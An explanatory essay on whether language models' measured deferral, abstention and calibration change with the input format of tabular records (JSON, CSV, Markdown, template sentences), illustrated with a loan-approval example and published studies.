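# Testing whether measured abstention and calibration in language models depend on the input format

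## Deferral, calibration and what it means for a measurement to be invariant

Large language models take text as input, so a table row must be turned into text before a model can judge it. This step is called serialization. The same row can become a JSON object (labelled values inside braces), a line of comma-separated values (CSV), a small table in the plain-text markup Markdown, or a few English sentences. These formats can all carry the same facts, but the choice of format may still affect how often the model passes a case on instead of deciding it, and how well its confidence matches its accuracy. People rely on both properties when they hand decisions to a model.

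*Accept or Deny?* (Azime, Kanubala and colleagues, 2025) illustrates serialization with a 32-year-old woman who wants a 48-month loan for her education, and writes her details both as JSON and as an English sentence. Suppose a model approves her application when it reads the JSON but refers it to a loan officer when it reads the sentence. An evaluator who tested only JSON would conclude that the model decides such cases alone. If the bank's software writes sentences, its loan officers would then receive files that nobody planned for. The opposite mistake is worse, because an evaluator who tested only sentences would report a cautious model, and a bank using JSON would get one that decides cases it was supposed to hand over. Testing thousands more applications in the same format would not reveal the problem.

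### Deferral and the deferral threshold

A model defers when it does not decide a case, either by withholding an answer (abstention) or by passing the case to a person (escalation). *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao et al., 2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query but treats it as a spectrum. At one end is a flat "I don't know", and further along are replies that decline to answer but still offer a guess. Anyone who counts deferrals therefore needs a rule for classifying these partial refusals and needs to apply it to every format.

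*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) gives a simple account of escalation, with loan approval as one of its tasks. The model makes a prediction, estimates its chance of being right, and escalates if the estimate falls below a level called the deferral threshold. The right threshold depends on costs. If a wrong loan decision costs four times as much as a loan officer's review, the break-even point is 75%, because a one-in-four chance of error then has the same expected cost as one review. The threshold a model actually uses has to be measured. From the models' behaviour, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred a threshold of 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano.

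A change of format could alter deferral in several ways. When the input is written as sentences, the model might have less confidence in its answer, or the same confidence but a higher threshold for acting. It might also make more mistakes on sentences, in which case it should defer more often. An evaluator therefore has to check accuracy and confidence before calling a higher deferral rate a fault.

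### Confidence and calibration

Confidence here means a number attached to an answer that gives the probability that the answer is right. An evaluator can ask the model for this number, calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to possible words, or ask the same question many times and count how often the answer recurs. Calibration is how closely confidence matches how often the answers are right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are right.

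A model's confidence can be well calibrated and still be useless for deferral. If a model assigns 78% confidence to its answer on every loan application and is right on 78% of them, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence cannot help decide which applications a person should see. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration as the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence. The AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The two do not always improve together. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026), which had models judge whether one variable directly causes another, found that asking one model to reason step by step lowered its ECE on three datasets without consistently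 improving its AUROC.

An average can also hide calibration errors, because overestimates and underestimates can cancel out. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used GPT-5-mini's escalations to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. The inferred estimate averaged 80%, close to the true accuracy of 78%, but it was 38 percentage points too low on one group of loan applications and 27 points too high on one group of Wikipedia comments.

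### Input format, response format and wording

The input format is the form in which the model receives the record. The response format is the form in which the model must answer, such as free prose, one word from a list, or a JSON object with set fields. The wording of the instruction is separate from both, and an evaluator can paraphrase it without changing the record or the response format. Because JSON can be either an input format or a response format, readers of studies of "JSON versus prose" need to check which one was varied.

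*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) kept the input and the question fixed and changed only the form of the answer. The questions had no answer in the material; one set asked how people had reacted to a social-media post whose replies were missing. GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 2% of trials when it answered in free prose. It invented one in all 40 trials when it had to fill a JSON form with required fields, and in none when the same form offered "insufficient evidence" as a value. The answer format had a very large effect on deferral, but the experiment doesn't show what happens when the input format changes, for example when a bank gives the model a loan application as JSON.

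The list of permitted answers can also affect how often a model abstains. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, added "Unknown" as an option to true/false logic questions, and three models chose it about 35% of the time on average. When asked again without that option, the models correctly answered about 66% of the questions on which they had abstained, where guessing would give 50%. Random words such as "Triangular" drew nearly as many abstentions as "Unknown". The loan test must therefore include the option to refer an application, under the same name, in every version of the request. Otherwise a difference between the JSON and sentence versions could come from the answer list.

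Wording seems to have milder effects in some settings. *I-CALM* (2026) tested GPT-4o mini with four paraphrases of one instruction and found that the calibration error of the model's stated confidence varied only slightly. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* found substantial variation across prompt styles, but those styles differed in more than surface wording, and some included a request for explicit reasoning.

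### Invariance

In psychology, a test has measurement invariance when people with the same ability have the same chances of each result, whatever group they belong to or whichever version they sit. For example, two pupils might be equally good at arithmetic, but one sits a test of bare sums and the other gets the same sums wrapped in long stories. If the second pupil scores lower because they read slowly, the marks are no longer a fair comparison of the pupils' arithmetic. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, argue that many tests of AI systems lack this property. They liken giving a language model a human personality test to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse.

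In the loan test, formats correspond to the groups of pupils, applications correspond to the sums, and the tendency to defer corresponds to arithmetic ability. The evaluator has one advantage over the school, because the same model can receive the same application in each format without remembering earlier attempts, whereas a pupil remembers a sum after doing it once.

Sühr and colleagues reason that when invariance fails, either the test is flawed or the trait differs between the groups. The same two explanations are possible for formats. One format may garble the record and distort the measurement. Or the model may have separate tendencies to defer for JSON and for sentences, in which case a deferral rate needs to be published with its format.

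The kind of error in a measurement also matters. A thermometer that reads one degree high for every patient is easy to correct. If it reads high for some patients and low for others, the ward's average may be correct even though the individual readings are unreliable.

### Same average, same treatment, same ranking

The claim that results "do not depend on the format" can mean three things. It can mean that the average rate stays the same, for example that the model refers 30% of applications whether they are written in JSON or in sentences. It can mean that each record gets the same treatment in both formats. Or it can mean that the ranking of models stays the same, so that the most cautious model on JSON is also the most cautious on sentences.

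Ten invented loan applications are enough to separate the average rate from the treatment of each record.

| Application | Model reads JSON | Model reads sentences | Same treatment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | approve | refer | no |
| 2 | approve | approve | yes |
| 3 | refer | approve | no |
| 4 | decline | refer | no |
| 5 | approve | approve | yes |
| 6 | decline | decline | yes |
| 7 | refer | refer | yes |
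| 8 | approve | decline | no |
| 9 | refer | approve | no |
| 10 | decline | decline | yes |

In both formats the model approves four applications, declines three and refers three, so the totals are identical, yet half of the applicants receive a different result. The loan officers get three files either way, but only application 7 is referred in both formats. With three referrals in each format, anywhere from zero to six applications could enter or leave the referral pile when the format changes, and the referral rate would be the same in every case. If every record gets the same treatment in both formats, the referral rate must stay the same, but the converse does not hold.

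Real data show the same pattern for decisions, though without an option to defer. Zhang, Ye and Zha (2026), in *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data*, had seven models classify table rows written in several formats. One of them, Kev-27B, returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Changing its input from a bare array to a list of named values changed 16.1% of its classifications but moved its Macro-F1, an overall score that weights every class equally, by only 0.6 points. This helps explain why studies can seem to disagree. *Do You Even Need More Data?* (2026) compared the average performance of five formats on 32 datasets and concluded that format matters less than fuller context or more examples. That may be right about averages, but it doesn't settle whether the format changes the decision for an individual applicant.

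If every model refers ten points more often on sentences, all the rates change but the ranking stays the same. When two models are close together, however, even a small change in the rates can reorder them. In the data of Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B placed fifth of seven on classification when rows came as arrays and third when they came as JSON. Its lead over the fourth-placed model on JSON was only 0.3 points, too small to support a conclusion. But it trailed Kev-27B by 3 points on arrays and led it by 3.6 on JSON, a reversal that is harder to attribute to chance.

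### Flips and the re-send rate

A flip is a decision on a record that changes when someone rewrites the request or sends it again. For the loan model, "refer" counts as a decision alongside "approve" and "decline", so the table above contains five flips. An evaluator has to know how many would have occurred without a format change before attributing them to the format. Many systems pick their words partly at random, so an identical request can produce a different decision. The re-send rate is the share of decisions that flip when the identical request is sent again.

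The re-send rate changes the interpretation of these figures a good deal. Kev-27B flipped 16.1% of its decisions on lists but only 0.6% on re-sent requests, so nearly all of its flips on lists go beyond ordinary variation. GPT-6 Luna, which Zhang and colleagues ran with random sampling on, flipped slightly more of its decisions on lists, 17.7%, but it also flipped 13.3% when the researchers repeated the original request.

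### What the published evidence varies

Most published studies of deferral and calibration vary something other than the input format. Usman changed the response format, Ling and colleagues changed the answer options, and *I-CALM* changed the wording. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that measured calibration depends on how confidence is read off the model. These results are indirect evidence, because they show that the measurements can change when the question stays the same, but not whether changing the input from JSON to sentences changes them. Direct evidence requires a study that varied the input format and measured deferral or calibration. Studies such as those of Azime and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues fall between the two, because they varied the input format but measured decisions with no option to defer.

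*Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) notes that earlier studies of tables all ask which format is best, and itself uses disagreement between formats as a sign that an answer is doubtful. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured both deferral and calibration on the same records in several formats, with a re-send rate for comparison.

*DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) comes close to testing whether deferral depends on input format. It includes two automatic gates that return "allow", "review" or "block" when a banking assistant proposes an action. "Review" is a form of deferral that withholds the action when required evidence is missing. Khatchadourian reversed the order of the keys and added spaces in the JSON of recorded tool calls, then measured how much more often each gate's verdict changed than it did on identical requests.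 This excess was 8.33 percentage points higher for one gate than for the other over 40 tasks, with a 95% interval from 0 to 17.5. The sample is small, both versions are JSON, and the count pools all verdict changes, so it is unknown how often the change in format added or removed a "review" verdict.

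## Writing the same record in different formats

A fair test needs several versions of each record that differ only in format. These are hard to produce because changing the format can also move the column names, reorder the fields, lengthen the text or drop a fact. If the sentence version of a loan application leaves out the applicant's debts, referring it to a loan officer is sensible, and the evaluator has measured the effect of the missing fact rather than the format.

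### One application in seven formats

An invented loan application has four fields. The credit score, which summarises how the applicant has repaid past debts, is 645. The debt-to-income ratio, the share of monthly income that goes on debt payments, is 38.5%. The loan amount is $12,000, and the number of years in the current job is missing.

```
Bare array
[645, 38.5, 12000, null]

Key-value list
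- credit score: 645
- debt-to-income ratio (%): 38.5
- loan amount (USD): 12000
- years in job:

CSV
credit score,debt-to-income ratio (%),loan amount (USD),years in job
645,38.5,12000,

JSON
{"credit score": 645, "debt-to-income ratio (%)": 38.5, "loan amount (USD)": 12000, "years in job": null}

Markdown table
| credit score | debt-to-income ratio (%) | loan amount (USD) | years in job |
|---|---|---|---|
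| 645 | 38.5 | 12000 | |

HTML
<table>
<tr><th>credit score</th><th>debt-to-income ratio (%)</th><th>loan amount (USD)</th><th>years in job</th></tr>
<tr><td>645</td><td>38.5</td><td>12000</td><td></td></tr>
</table>

Template sentences
The credit score is 645. The debt-to-income ratio (%) is 38.5. The loan amount (USD) is 12000. The years in job is unknown.
```

The bare array is not a fair version of the record, because nothing in it identifies 645 as a credit score. Zhang, Ye and Zha use an array as their starting format, but they put a description of the fields before it, so the names are present but separate from the values. They treat an array without names as having lost information. Kev-27B changed 41% of its classifications when the names were missing, compared with 14 to 17% in the four formats that kept them, so an evaluator who overlooked the loss would greatly overestimate the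 effect of format.

The list, the JSON and the sentences put each name beside its value. In CSV, Markdown and HTML, the names are in a header row, and the reader has to match them to the values by position. That is easy with one row, but in a long table the header may be hundreds of lines above the value. JSON avoids this by repeating every name in every row, which uses more tokens, the words and word fragments into which a model's input is split. A hundred employee records with four fields contain 400 names in JSON, but only four in a format with a header row. In *JTON*, Nandakishore (2026) measured the difference using a variant of JSON that gives the names only once. It took 1,349 tokens for these records, compared with 1,742 for ordinary JSON, or about one token fewer per repeated name.

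Repetition may also help the model. *TABQAWORLD* (2026) found slightly better answers to questions about tables in JSON than in Markdown or LaTeX (a typesetting language), and suggested that a single header becomes less useful as a table grows. The comparison cannot confirm this explanation because JSON also differs from the other two formats in punctuation and length.

Formats also differ in what they can express. JSON distinguishes the number 645 from the text "645", and a null from empty text. Nandakishore points out that CSV makes neither distinction. CSV also can't place one record inside another. If two people apply for a loan together, JSON can give each of them a block with their own income and debts, while CSV needs extra columns such as "second applicant's income". According to Kim, Kang and Jung (2026) in *LTEM*, HTML and LaTeX allow merged cells and headers grouped under other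 headers, but CSV and Markdown allow neither.

Kim and colleagues had five models answer questions about 1,089 synthetic tables, about 60% of which contained merged cells or more complex structures. The models refused to answer 0.46% of the time when the table was in Markdown and 0.30% when it was in HTML. Some of the Markdown refusals may have been reasonable, because the table had lost part of its structure. But CSV loses the same structures and drew refusals only 0.22% of the time, so that loss can't fully explain Markdown's higher refusal rate.

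Length varies a great deal between formats. Kim and colleagues' tables averaged 149 tokens in CSV, 217 in Markdown and 392 in HTML. In *TeleTables* (2026), tables from telecommunications documents needed 42% fewer tokens in Markdown than in HTML. For a single record, the gap between CSV and JSON is small because each field name appears once in both. The loan application has 105 characters in JSON and 84 in CSV.

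The same record can vary in length and layout even within one named format. Nandakishore counted 88 tokens for five employee records in compact JSON and 168 in JSON with the usual line breaks and indentation. The survey *Tabular Data Understanding with LLMs* (Wu, Ritter and Xu, 2025) notes that datasets described as JSON can have very different internal structures. One program may write a list of applicants and another a list of columns, so an evaluator should publish the exact text of an example in each format.

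### Checking that the facts are the same

The safest way to produce the versions is to write them all from one master copy. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) do this in *Not as Sweet by Another Name* with medical questions, social decisions and the records of credit-card clients. They turn each case into a neutral intermediate form and then write it out as plain text, Markdown, JSON and CSV, following three rules. Every version must contain the same facts and the same relationships between them. Each format must look as it does in real use, so a CSV file has to divide the facts among cells instead of putting a whole paragraph in one. The instruction to the model must also stay the same, which is easy to get wrong by accident, for instance by writing "read the JSON below" in one version and "read the table below" in another.

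However, they upload the versions as files to commercial services, whose software extracts and reorganises the contents before the model reads them. A CSV file may therefore reach the model in another format, and the experiment tests the software as well as the model. An evaluator who wants to study the model alone has to put the text directly in the request.

A round-trip check tests whether the versions match. A program tries to rebuild the original record from each version, and the evaluator compares the result with the master copy field by field. Zhang, Ye and Zha recovered every cell and header of their tables in this way. *TrustDABench* (2026), a benchmark for data analysis, similarly requires whoever converts a value to convert it back and prove that the two are equal, without confusing a null, a zero and the text "0".

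The program may use only what the model receives. If it is hard-coded to treat the first number as the credit score, it will rebuild the record from the bare array perfectly, although the model cannot. Even a strict check shows only that a program following fixed rules can recover the information. A model might still interpret two versions differently, and the check can miss several kinds of change.

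*VRLLM* (2026), which trains language models to classify table rows, converts numerical fields to integers when it writes them as text. A debt-to-income ratio of 38.5% would become 38% or 39%, which could move the applicant across a lending limit. A check that the formats contain the same information catches this only if it compares the text with the unrounded original. Extra digits can also be a problem. Zhang, Ye and Zha wrote some numbers with three decimals instead of two, and left this version out of their totals because it added precision.

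Converting 38.5% to 0.385 loses no information if the unit is clear, but the model then has to interpret a different number. *TrustDABench* uses such conversions to make its tasks harder. A test of format should keep the original units. Zhang, Ye and Zha did not convert units or rename columns, so their results don't show how much either would matter.

**Missing values.** In the seven versions above, the missing years in the job are null in the array and the JSON, blank in four other versions and "unknown" in the sentences. A program that reads all three as missing will report a perfect match, but the word "unknown" might make a model more cautious than a blank would. Another option is to leave the field out. *JoLT* (2025), which uses language models to predict table values, found that leaving missing fields out worked at least as well as filling them with estimates. But without the field,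 a model cannot tell that the bank lacks the information.

A value can also be missing because the field doesn't apply. A retired applicant has no years in a current job to report, while an employed applicant's years may be missing because a clerk forgot to ask. *NANO* (2026), a method for learning from tables, represents "not applicable" separately from other cells and adds information from the columns that explain it, which might include employment status in this example. In the loan test, the master copy should record which case applies, and every version should express it in the same words, such as "not recorded". This makes the JSON slightly unnatural because most software would write a null. An evaluator interested in a particular bank's software can run a second comparison using each format's usual marker.

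**Order and truncation.** Row order matters when a request contains several applications and the question mentions "the first applicant", but not when it contains only one. Zhang, Ye and Zha met this problem with claims about tables, and excluded claims that referred to positions when they counted changed decisions. Wu and colleagues describe how long tables are often cut short or sampled to fit limits on input length. At the average lengths that Kim and colleagues measured, a limit that just fits 100 applications in CSV would fit about 38 in HTML. A round-trip check on the full HTML file would still recover all 100, so the evaluator has to run the check on the text that reached the model.

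A sentence written from a record can add a judgement or a reason that the record does not contain. "The credit score is only 645" adds a judgement, and "The applicant wants 12,000 dollars because their debts are high" adds a reason. Both contain the right number, so a program that checks only for the four original values will pass them.

### Template sentences and text from a model

Template sentences avoid most of these additions, because a program inserts each name and value into a fixed pattern. The sentences are stiff, as in "The years in job is unknown", but predictable. The evaluator can also run the check in the opposite direction, by rewriting the recovered record with the same template and comparing the two texts character by character, which would reveal an extra "only" or "because".

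Asking a language model to write the sentences gives more natural prose than a template but less control. *TabLLM* (Hegselmann, Buendia and colleagues, 2023), one of the first broad comparisons, tested nine serializations. Two used templates to produce either a list of names and values or sentences of the form "The age is 42". Three used language models to turn the fields into prose. The other four removed or scrambled information by omitting the column names, attaching them to the wrong values, swapping the values within each column, or keeping at most ten fields. Later that year, *Tabular Representation, Noisy Operators, and Impacts on Table Structure Understanding Tasks* (Singha, Cambronero and colleagues, 2023) compared eight table formats and added eight kinds of noise to imitate messy data.

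The model-written versions in *TabLLM* sometimes dropped fields, even though Hegselmann and colleagues tried to prevent this by passing the fields to two of the models one or two at a time. They also included invented content, such as "this car is a good choice", which GPT-3 added to a description in a dataset where the task was to rate cars. That addition comes close to supplying the answer. None of the three model-written versions performed as well as the templates. Part of that gap must come from changed content, so it is weak evidence about whether models read natural prose better or worse than lists.

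*Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026) gives a rough measure of how much information a model can lose when it converts a record to another format. The study used 1,000 medical exam cases, each retold in a clinical voice and in two patient voices, one shaped by money and work, the other by family and tradition. The tested models first converted each story into either a JSON form with fixed fields or a short piece of clinical prose, then answered the exam question from that version alone. A separate model judged how many of the story's facts each version kept.

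| Voice of the story | Facts kept in JSON | Facts kept in prose |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical | 80% | 96% |
| Money and work | 73% | 84% |
| Family and tradition | 72% | 81% |

Answers based on the JSON were 7.1 percentage points less accurate on average, and less accurate for all 11 models that could follow the procedure. This does not show that JSON is a poor input format, because the form had no field for remedies the patient had taken or for exposures to possible causes of illness, while the instructions for the prose asked the model to keep both. A JSON form with fields for these might have done better. The percentages also depend on one model's judgement, which no clinician checked.

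Some of the prose rewrites added details that were not in the story, which counting the surviving facts would not detect. Among the rewrites for the two patient voices, 34% added a numerical age, and half of these ages were wrong by about eight years or more. Invented vital signs, laboratory values or drug doses appeared in 29% of the rewrites for the money-and-work voice and 19% for the family-and-tradition voice. The equivalent for a loan application would be a fluent paragraph with an invented salary. Model-written summaries are worth testing if a bank's software uses them, but the result then describes the combined behavior of the model that writes the summary and the model that makes the decision.

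### Changing one property at a time

Two formats that state the same facts may still differ in several ways. Replacing the array with JSON, for example, changes the punctuation, lengthens the text and moves each name next to its value. If a model then refers more applications, the evaluator knows that the format made a difference but not which of these changes was responsible. Comparing more closely matched formats narrows down the cause.

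| Pair to compare | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| JSON with the fields in the original and in reverse order | order | names, values, punctuation, length |
| Compact JSON and indented JSON | length, spacing | names, values, order, symbols |
| JSON with names beside values, and JSON with all names in one list and all values in another | distance between name and value | names, values, order |
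| Key-value list and JSON | punctuation, line breaks | names, values, order, closeness of name and value |
| Key-value list and template sentences | punctuation, connecting words | names, values, order |

Zhang, Ye and Zha separate order from format by shuffling or reversing the columns, moving the names, descriptions and values together, while keeping the row as an array. Their comparisons between the array and the other formats still change several properties at once. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tries to separate the effect of structure from that of syntax by writing the same text in four ways.

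Properties of the input need to be tested in combination when one changes the effect of another. Suppose a model refers 20% of applications in JSON and 30% in sentences when the credit score comes first, but 28% in JSON and 30% in sentences when the fields are reversed. Switching to sentences adds ten points in the first order and two in the second, so an evaluator who tried only one order could report a large effect of format or almost none. Testing both formats in both orders takes four versions of each application, but it lets the evaluator see that eight of the ten points depend on the order.

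Length is the hardest property to isolate, because making a text longer means adding something to it. Indentation is a fairly harmless addition. If a model behaves the same on compact and indented JSON, even though the indented version has nearly twice as many tokens, then length alone is unlikely to explain a difference between JSON and HTML. Length could still be the reason, since a model may process several hundred HTML tags differently from the same number of spaces.

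## How input format changes model decisions on tables

Once the versions of a record match, an evaluator can send them to a model and count the decisions that change. The most useful evidence comes from Zhang, Ye and Zha, but their models had no option to defer, so the results are only indirect evidence of how format affects deferral.

### Seven models and 21 kinds of rewrite

Four of the seven models (Kev-27B, Jev, Clef and GPT-6 Luna Decisions) are typed decision models, which return probabilities instead of text. The other three (GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and Llama-3.3-70B) are ordinary language models that write their answers. Clef and Kev-27B are both derived from Qwen3.8-27B, and OpenAI built GPT-6 Luna Decisions on GPT-6 Luna.

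The models sorted 3,481 table rows into classes, checked 2,000 claims against Wikipedia tables, and looked for anomalous records among 5,059 samples. They received each request in its original form and then in whichever of the 21 rewrites suited the task. Some rewrites changed the question, for example by reversing the list of permitted answers or renaming the answers A and B. Others changed the format of the table or the order of its rows and columns. For row classification, six rewrites changed the row itself. Four of these turned the original array into a key-value list, sentences, a JSON object or a Markdown table, and the other two shuffled or reversed the columns.

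Each of the four new formats changed between 12% and 21% of the classifications, whichever model made them. The results for JSON are typical.

| Model | Changed by JSON | Changed by re-sending | Change in Macro-F1 with JSON | Changed by at least one of six table rewrites | Most that re-send noise could explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 14.7% | 4.7% | +4.3 | 33.8% | 25.3% |
| Clef | 13.7% | 1.6% | +0.9 | 31.7% | 9.0% |
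| Kev-27B | 17.0% | 0.6% | +0.8 | 32.2% | 3.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 17.6% | 0.0% | +3.6 | 39.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 17.6% | 13.3% | +4.0 | 42.8% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17.4% | 1.1% | +7.4 | 31.8% | 6.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17.5% | 0.4% | +3.7 | 35.5% | 2.4% |

The last column accounts for the possibility that a decision flips at least once by chance across six rewrites. If each rewrite flipped decisions independently at the re-send rate *p*, a share of 1 − (1 − *p*)⁶ would change at least once. This overstates the noise, because random flips tend to recur on the same rows. Noise could therefore explain changes in at most 3.6% of Kev-27B's rows, but 32.2% changed.

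The flips were also concentrated in a minority of rows. Only 32% of Kev-27B's rows flipped under any of the six rewrites, but the flip rates for the six rewrites add up to 93%, so a row that flipped at all did so under about three of them on average.

GPT-6 Luna's results are harder to interpret, because each of the four formats changed its decisions only about four percentage points more often than re-sending did. Noise alone could also explain why 42.8% of its rows changed at least once. But random sampling can also hide a format effect. Suppose a model approves an application in 70% of attempts when it reads JSON and in 50% when it reads sentences. Two JSON attempts disagree 42% of the time, while a JSON attempt and a sentence attempt disagree 50% of the time. The flip rate is only 8 points higher than the re-send rate, although the applicant's chance of approval is 20 points lower with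 sentences.

Results from GPT-6 Luna Decisions support this reading. It never changed a classification when the researchers re-sent the request, but it changed 17% to 18% of classifications on the same four formats. But OpenAI does not document how the service computes its probabilities, so the two products may differ in more than sampling. On the claims task, JSON appeared to have a larger effect on GPT-6 Luna, which changed 19.9% of its verdicts, compared with 13.5% when the request was re-sent. However, 7.3% of its answers there were unusable, and the researchers count these as changed verdicts.

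### What the array does to these figures

Zhang, Ye and Zha define a flip on row classification as a decision that differs from the model's decision on the array. This doesn't measure how often the model's decisions differ between JSON and sentences, which the bank in the loan example needs to know. Kev-27B's decisions differed from its array decisions on 17.0% of rows in JSON and 14.4% in sentences, so its JSON and sentence decisions could differ from each other on anywhere from 2.6% to 31.4% of rows.

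The array was also the weakest format for six of the seven models, so part of the 12% to 21% probably reflects moving away from an awkward starting format. The claims task started from a more ordinary layout, with a header line and a separator between cells. Switching that task to JSON changed 4% to 10% of the decision models' verdicts and 7% to 8% of the verdicts from Qwen3.8-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. On anomaly detection, JSON changed 3% to 9% of the decision models' verdicts. These rates are lower but, for most of the models, still several times the re-send rate.

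Shuffling or reversing the columns changed 15% to 23% of classifications, as many as changing the format did. The decision models read 16 rows in each request, and Clef changed 14.9% of its classifications when the researchers only shuffled the questions about those rows. A bank that sent Clef its applications in batches would therefore have to consider their order as much as their format.

When the researchers renamed or reordered the permitted answers in the question, Jev, Clef and Kev-27B changed only 2% to 8% of their classifications, while Qwen3.8-27B and Llama-3.3-70B changed 14% to 30%. (Clef's software sorts the answers first, which protects it from reordering.) This advantage disappeared when the researchers rewrote the table, and Clef and Kev-27B changed classifications about as often as the Qwen model they were trained from.

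### Why many flips cancel out

A third of the rows are vulnerable even though the overall score moves little, at least for models such as Kev-27B. Zhang, Ye and Zha explain this through the margin, which is the log probability of the chosen answer minus that of the best alternative. A decision flips when a rewrite makes its margin negative.

The same shift in margin can reverse a close decision without reversing a confident one. Suppose a model that can only approve or decline is given two invented applications. It approves the first with a probability of 55%, a margin of ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20, and the second with a probability of 95%, a margin of ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. If writing the applications as sentences lowers both margins by 0.5, the first margin falls to −0.30 and the model declines that application. The second falls to 2.44, and the model still approves it, with a probability of 92%.

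In practice, the size and direction of the push vary between applications. If the push is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, a decision with margin *m* flips with probability Φ(−*m*/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.5, the decision on the 55% application flips about a third of the time, and the decision on the 95% application almost never flips.

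This explains why low confidence should predict flips, since confidence and margin rise and fall together. It also explains why the flips should cancel out. A model is right about half the time on its borderline cases. Among the quarter of row classifications with the lowest confidence, the four decision models were right 43% to 52% of the time. Suppose 16 of 100 decisions flip in a two-class task, and eight of those were originally right. The flips make those eight wrong and the other eight right, so accuracy does not change.

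The researchers tested this account by sorting the decision models' answers into ten groups by margin and predicting each group's flip rate, assuming that a format change adds a small push almost unrelated to the record. The predictions matched the observed rates. On row classification, 77% to 81% of the decisions in the least confident quarter changed under at least one table rewrite, compared with only 1% to 3% in the most confident quarter. Because flips were so concentrated among low-confidence rows, asking again about only the least confident rows brought most of the benefit of asking again about all of them.

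In ordinary language models, confidence was a less reliable sign that a decision would survive a table rewrite. GPT-6 Luna returns no probabilities, so the researchers measured confidence by asking each of these models the same question ten times and taking the share of answers that agreed with its original decision. This worked tolerably for Qwen3.8-27B, but for Llama-3.3-70B, table rewrites changed 27% of even the most confident quarter of classifications. The confidence that models stated in words was less reliable still. On the claims task, table rewrites changed 61.6% of the quarter of verdicts in which GPT-6 Luna stated the most confidence, compared with 60.8% of all its verdicts, so its stated confidence did not help predict which verdicts would change.

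A small random push also can't explain the effect of reversing the answer list for GPT-6 Luna Decisions, which changed 23% of its classifications, including 14% of those with a probability of 0.8 or more. Nearly all the flips went to whichever answer now came first, which looks like a strong bias toward the first position. The flips caused by rewriting a table don't always cancel out either. Qwen3.8-27B gained 7.4 points of Macro-F1 when its rows changed from arrays to JSON, so many of its flips must have been corrections.

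Stable answers can also be wrong. On 23% of the rows, Jev gave the same wrong answer under the original request and all six table rewrites. Its confidence averaged 0.78 in these answers and 0.79 in stable correct ones. Referring every application below some confidence threshold to a loan officer would catch many of the decisions that a new format could flip, but it would miss most of these stable errors. Comparing formats wouldn't expose them either.

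### When the flips do not cancel

The commercial services that Zhang, Cheng and colleagues tested behaved less predictably. The researchers uploaded 250 cases from each of four datasets, each as plain text, Markdown, JSON and CSV. The services came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba and ran older models such as GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, the decision changed with the format in 41.33% of cases. The average was 15% for a set of social decisions and 62% for the credit-card clients, and Google's service was inconsistent on 92% of those clients.

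These percentages include random variation, because the researchers did not subtract a re-send rate. They did, however, run every case three times. On a set of health records they had assembled, OpenAI's service gave the same decision in all three runs for over 95% of cases in plain text, Markdown and JSON, but for 14% in CSV. The amount of noise depended on the format, so a re-send rate measured on one format may not apply to another. Zhang, Ye and Zha re-sent only the original form of each request, so their baselines could miss such a difference.

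Noise is unlikely to explain all of the inconsistency between formats. When the researchers took the majority decision of three runs in each format, inconsistency on the medical questions and health records fell by only about seven percentage points on average. But a majority vote of three removes little noise when the runs disagree as often as they did on CSV.

Comparing the number of changed decisions with the change in accuracy shows whether newly correct decisions offset newly incorrect ones. The following figures all compare a format with plain text.

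| Service | Cases | Format | Decisions changed | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | medical exam questions | JSON | 10.7% | +1.5 points |
| Google | medical exam questions | CSV | 14.2% | −1.2 points |
| Anthropic | health records | Markdown | 23.6% | −3.1 points |
| OpenAI | health records | CSV | 29.8% | −28.8 points |
| Alibaba | health records | CSV | 56.0% | −56.0 points |

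The first three rows fit the pattern of borderline cases changing in both directions, but the last two do not. Alibaba's service changed 56% of its decisions and lost 56 points of accuracy, so every changed decision had been right in plain text. A small effect on borderline cases could hardly cause that, so a fault in how the service's software handled CSV files is more likely.

CSV did no such damage when Zhang, Ye and Zha put it directly in the request. For all seven models, it changed fewer verdicts on the claims task than any of the other four formats they tried, although CSV was also the format most like their original. An evaluator who uploads CSV files may therefore measure a large effect that has little to do with how a model reads comma-separated text.

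### Who is affected by the changed decisions

Even if the flips cancel out in the total, they may affect some groups of people more than others. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues describe a 50-year-old married man whose credit-card account had been inactive for five months, with one late payment in six. Given his record in Markdown, Google's service predicted with 80% confidence that he would default, citing the late payment and the balance he carried over. Given the same record in JSON, it predicted with 95% confidence that he would not, and the evidence it cited included his age, sex and marital status. Its stated confidence was high for both predictions even though they conflicted, which is another reason to distrust stated confidence. The reasons a model cites do not always determine its answer, so the example is weaker evidence of bias than of inconsistency.

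The researchers also looked for differences between groups. On the health records, three of the services treated some combinations of age and job differently in CSV but alike in the other formats. It is hard to tell how large the differences were because the disparity score divides each gap by the spread of the gaps across formats. If one format has a gap and the others have none, the score is the same whether that gap is two percentage points or fifty. A small gap could also arise by chance, since some services were erratic on CSV.

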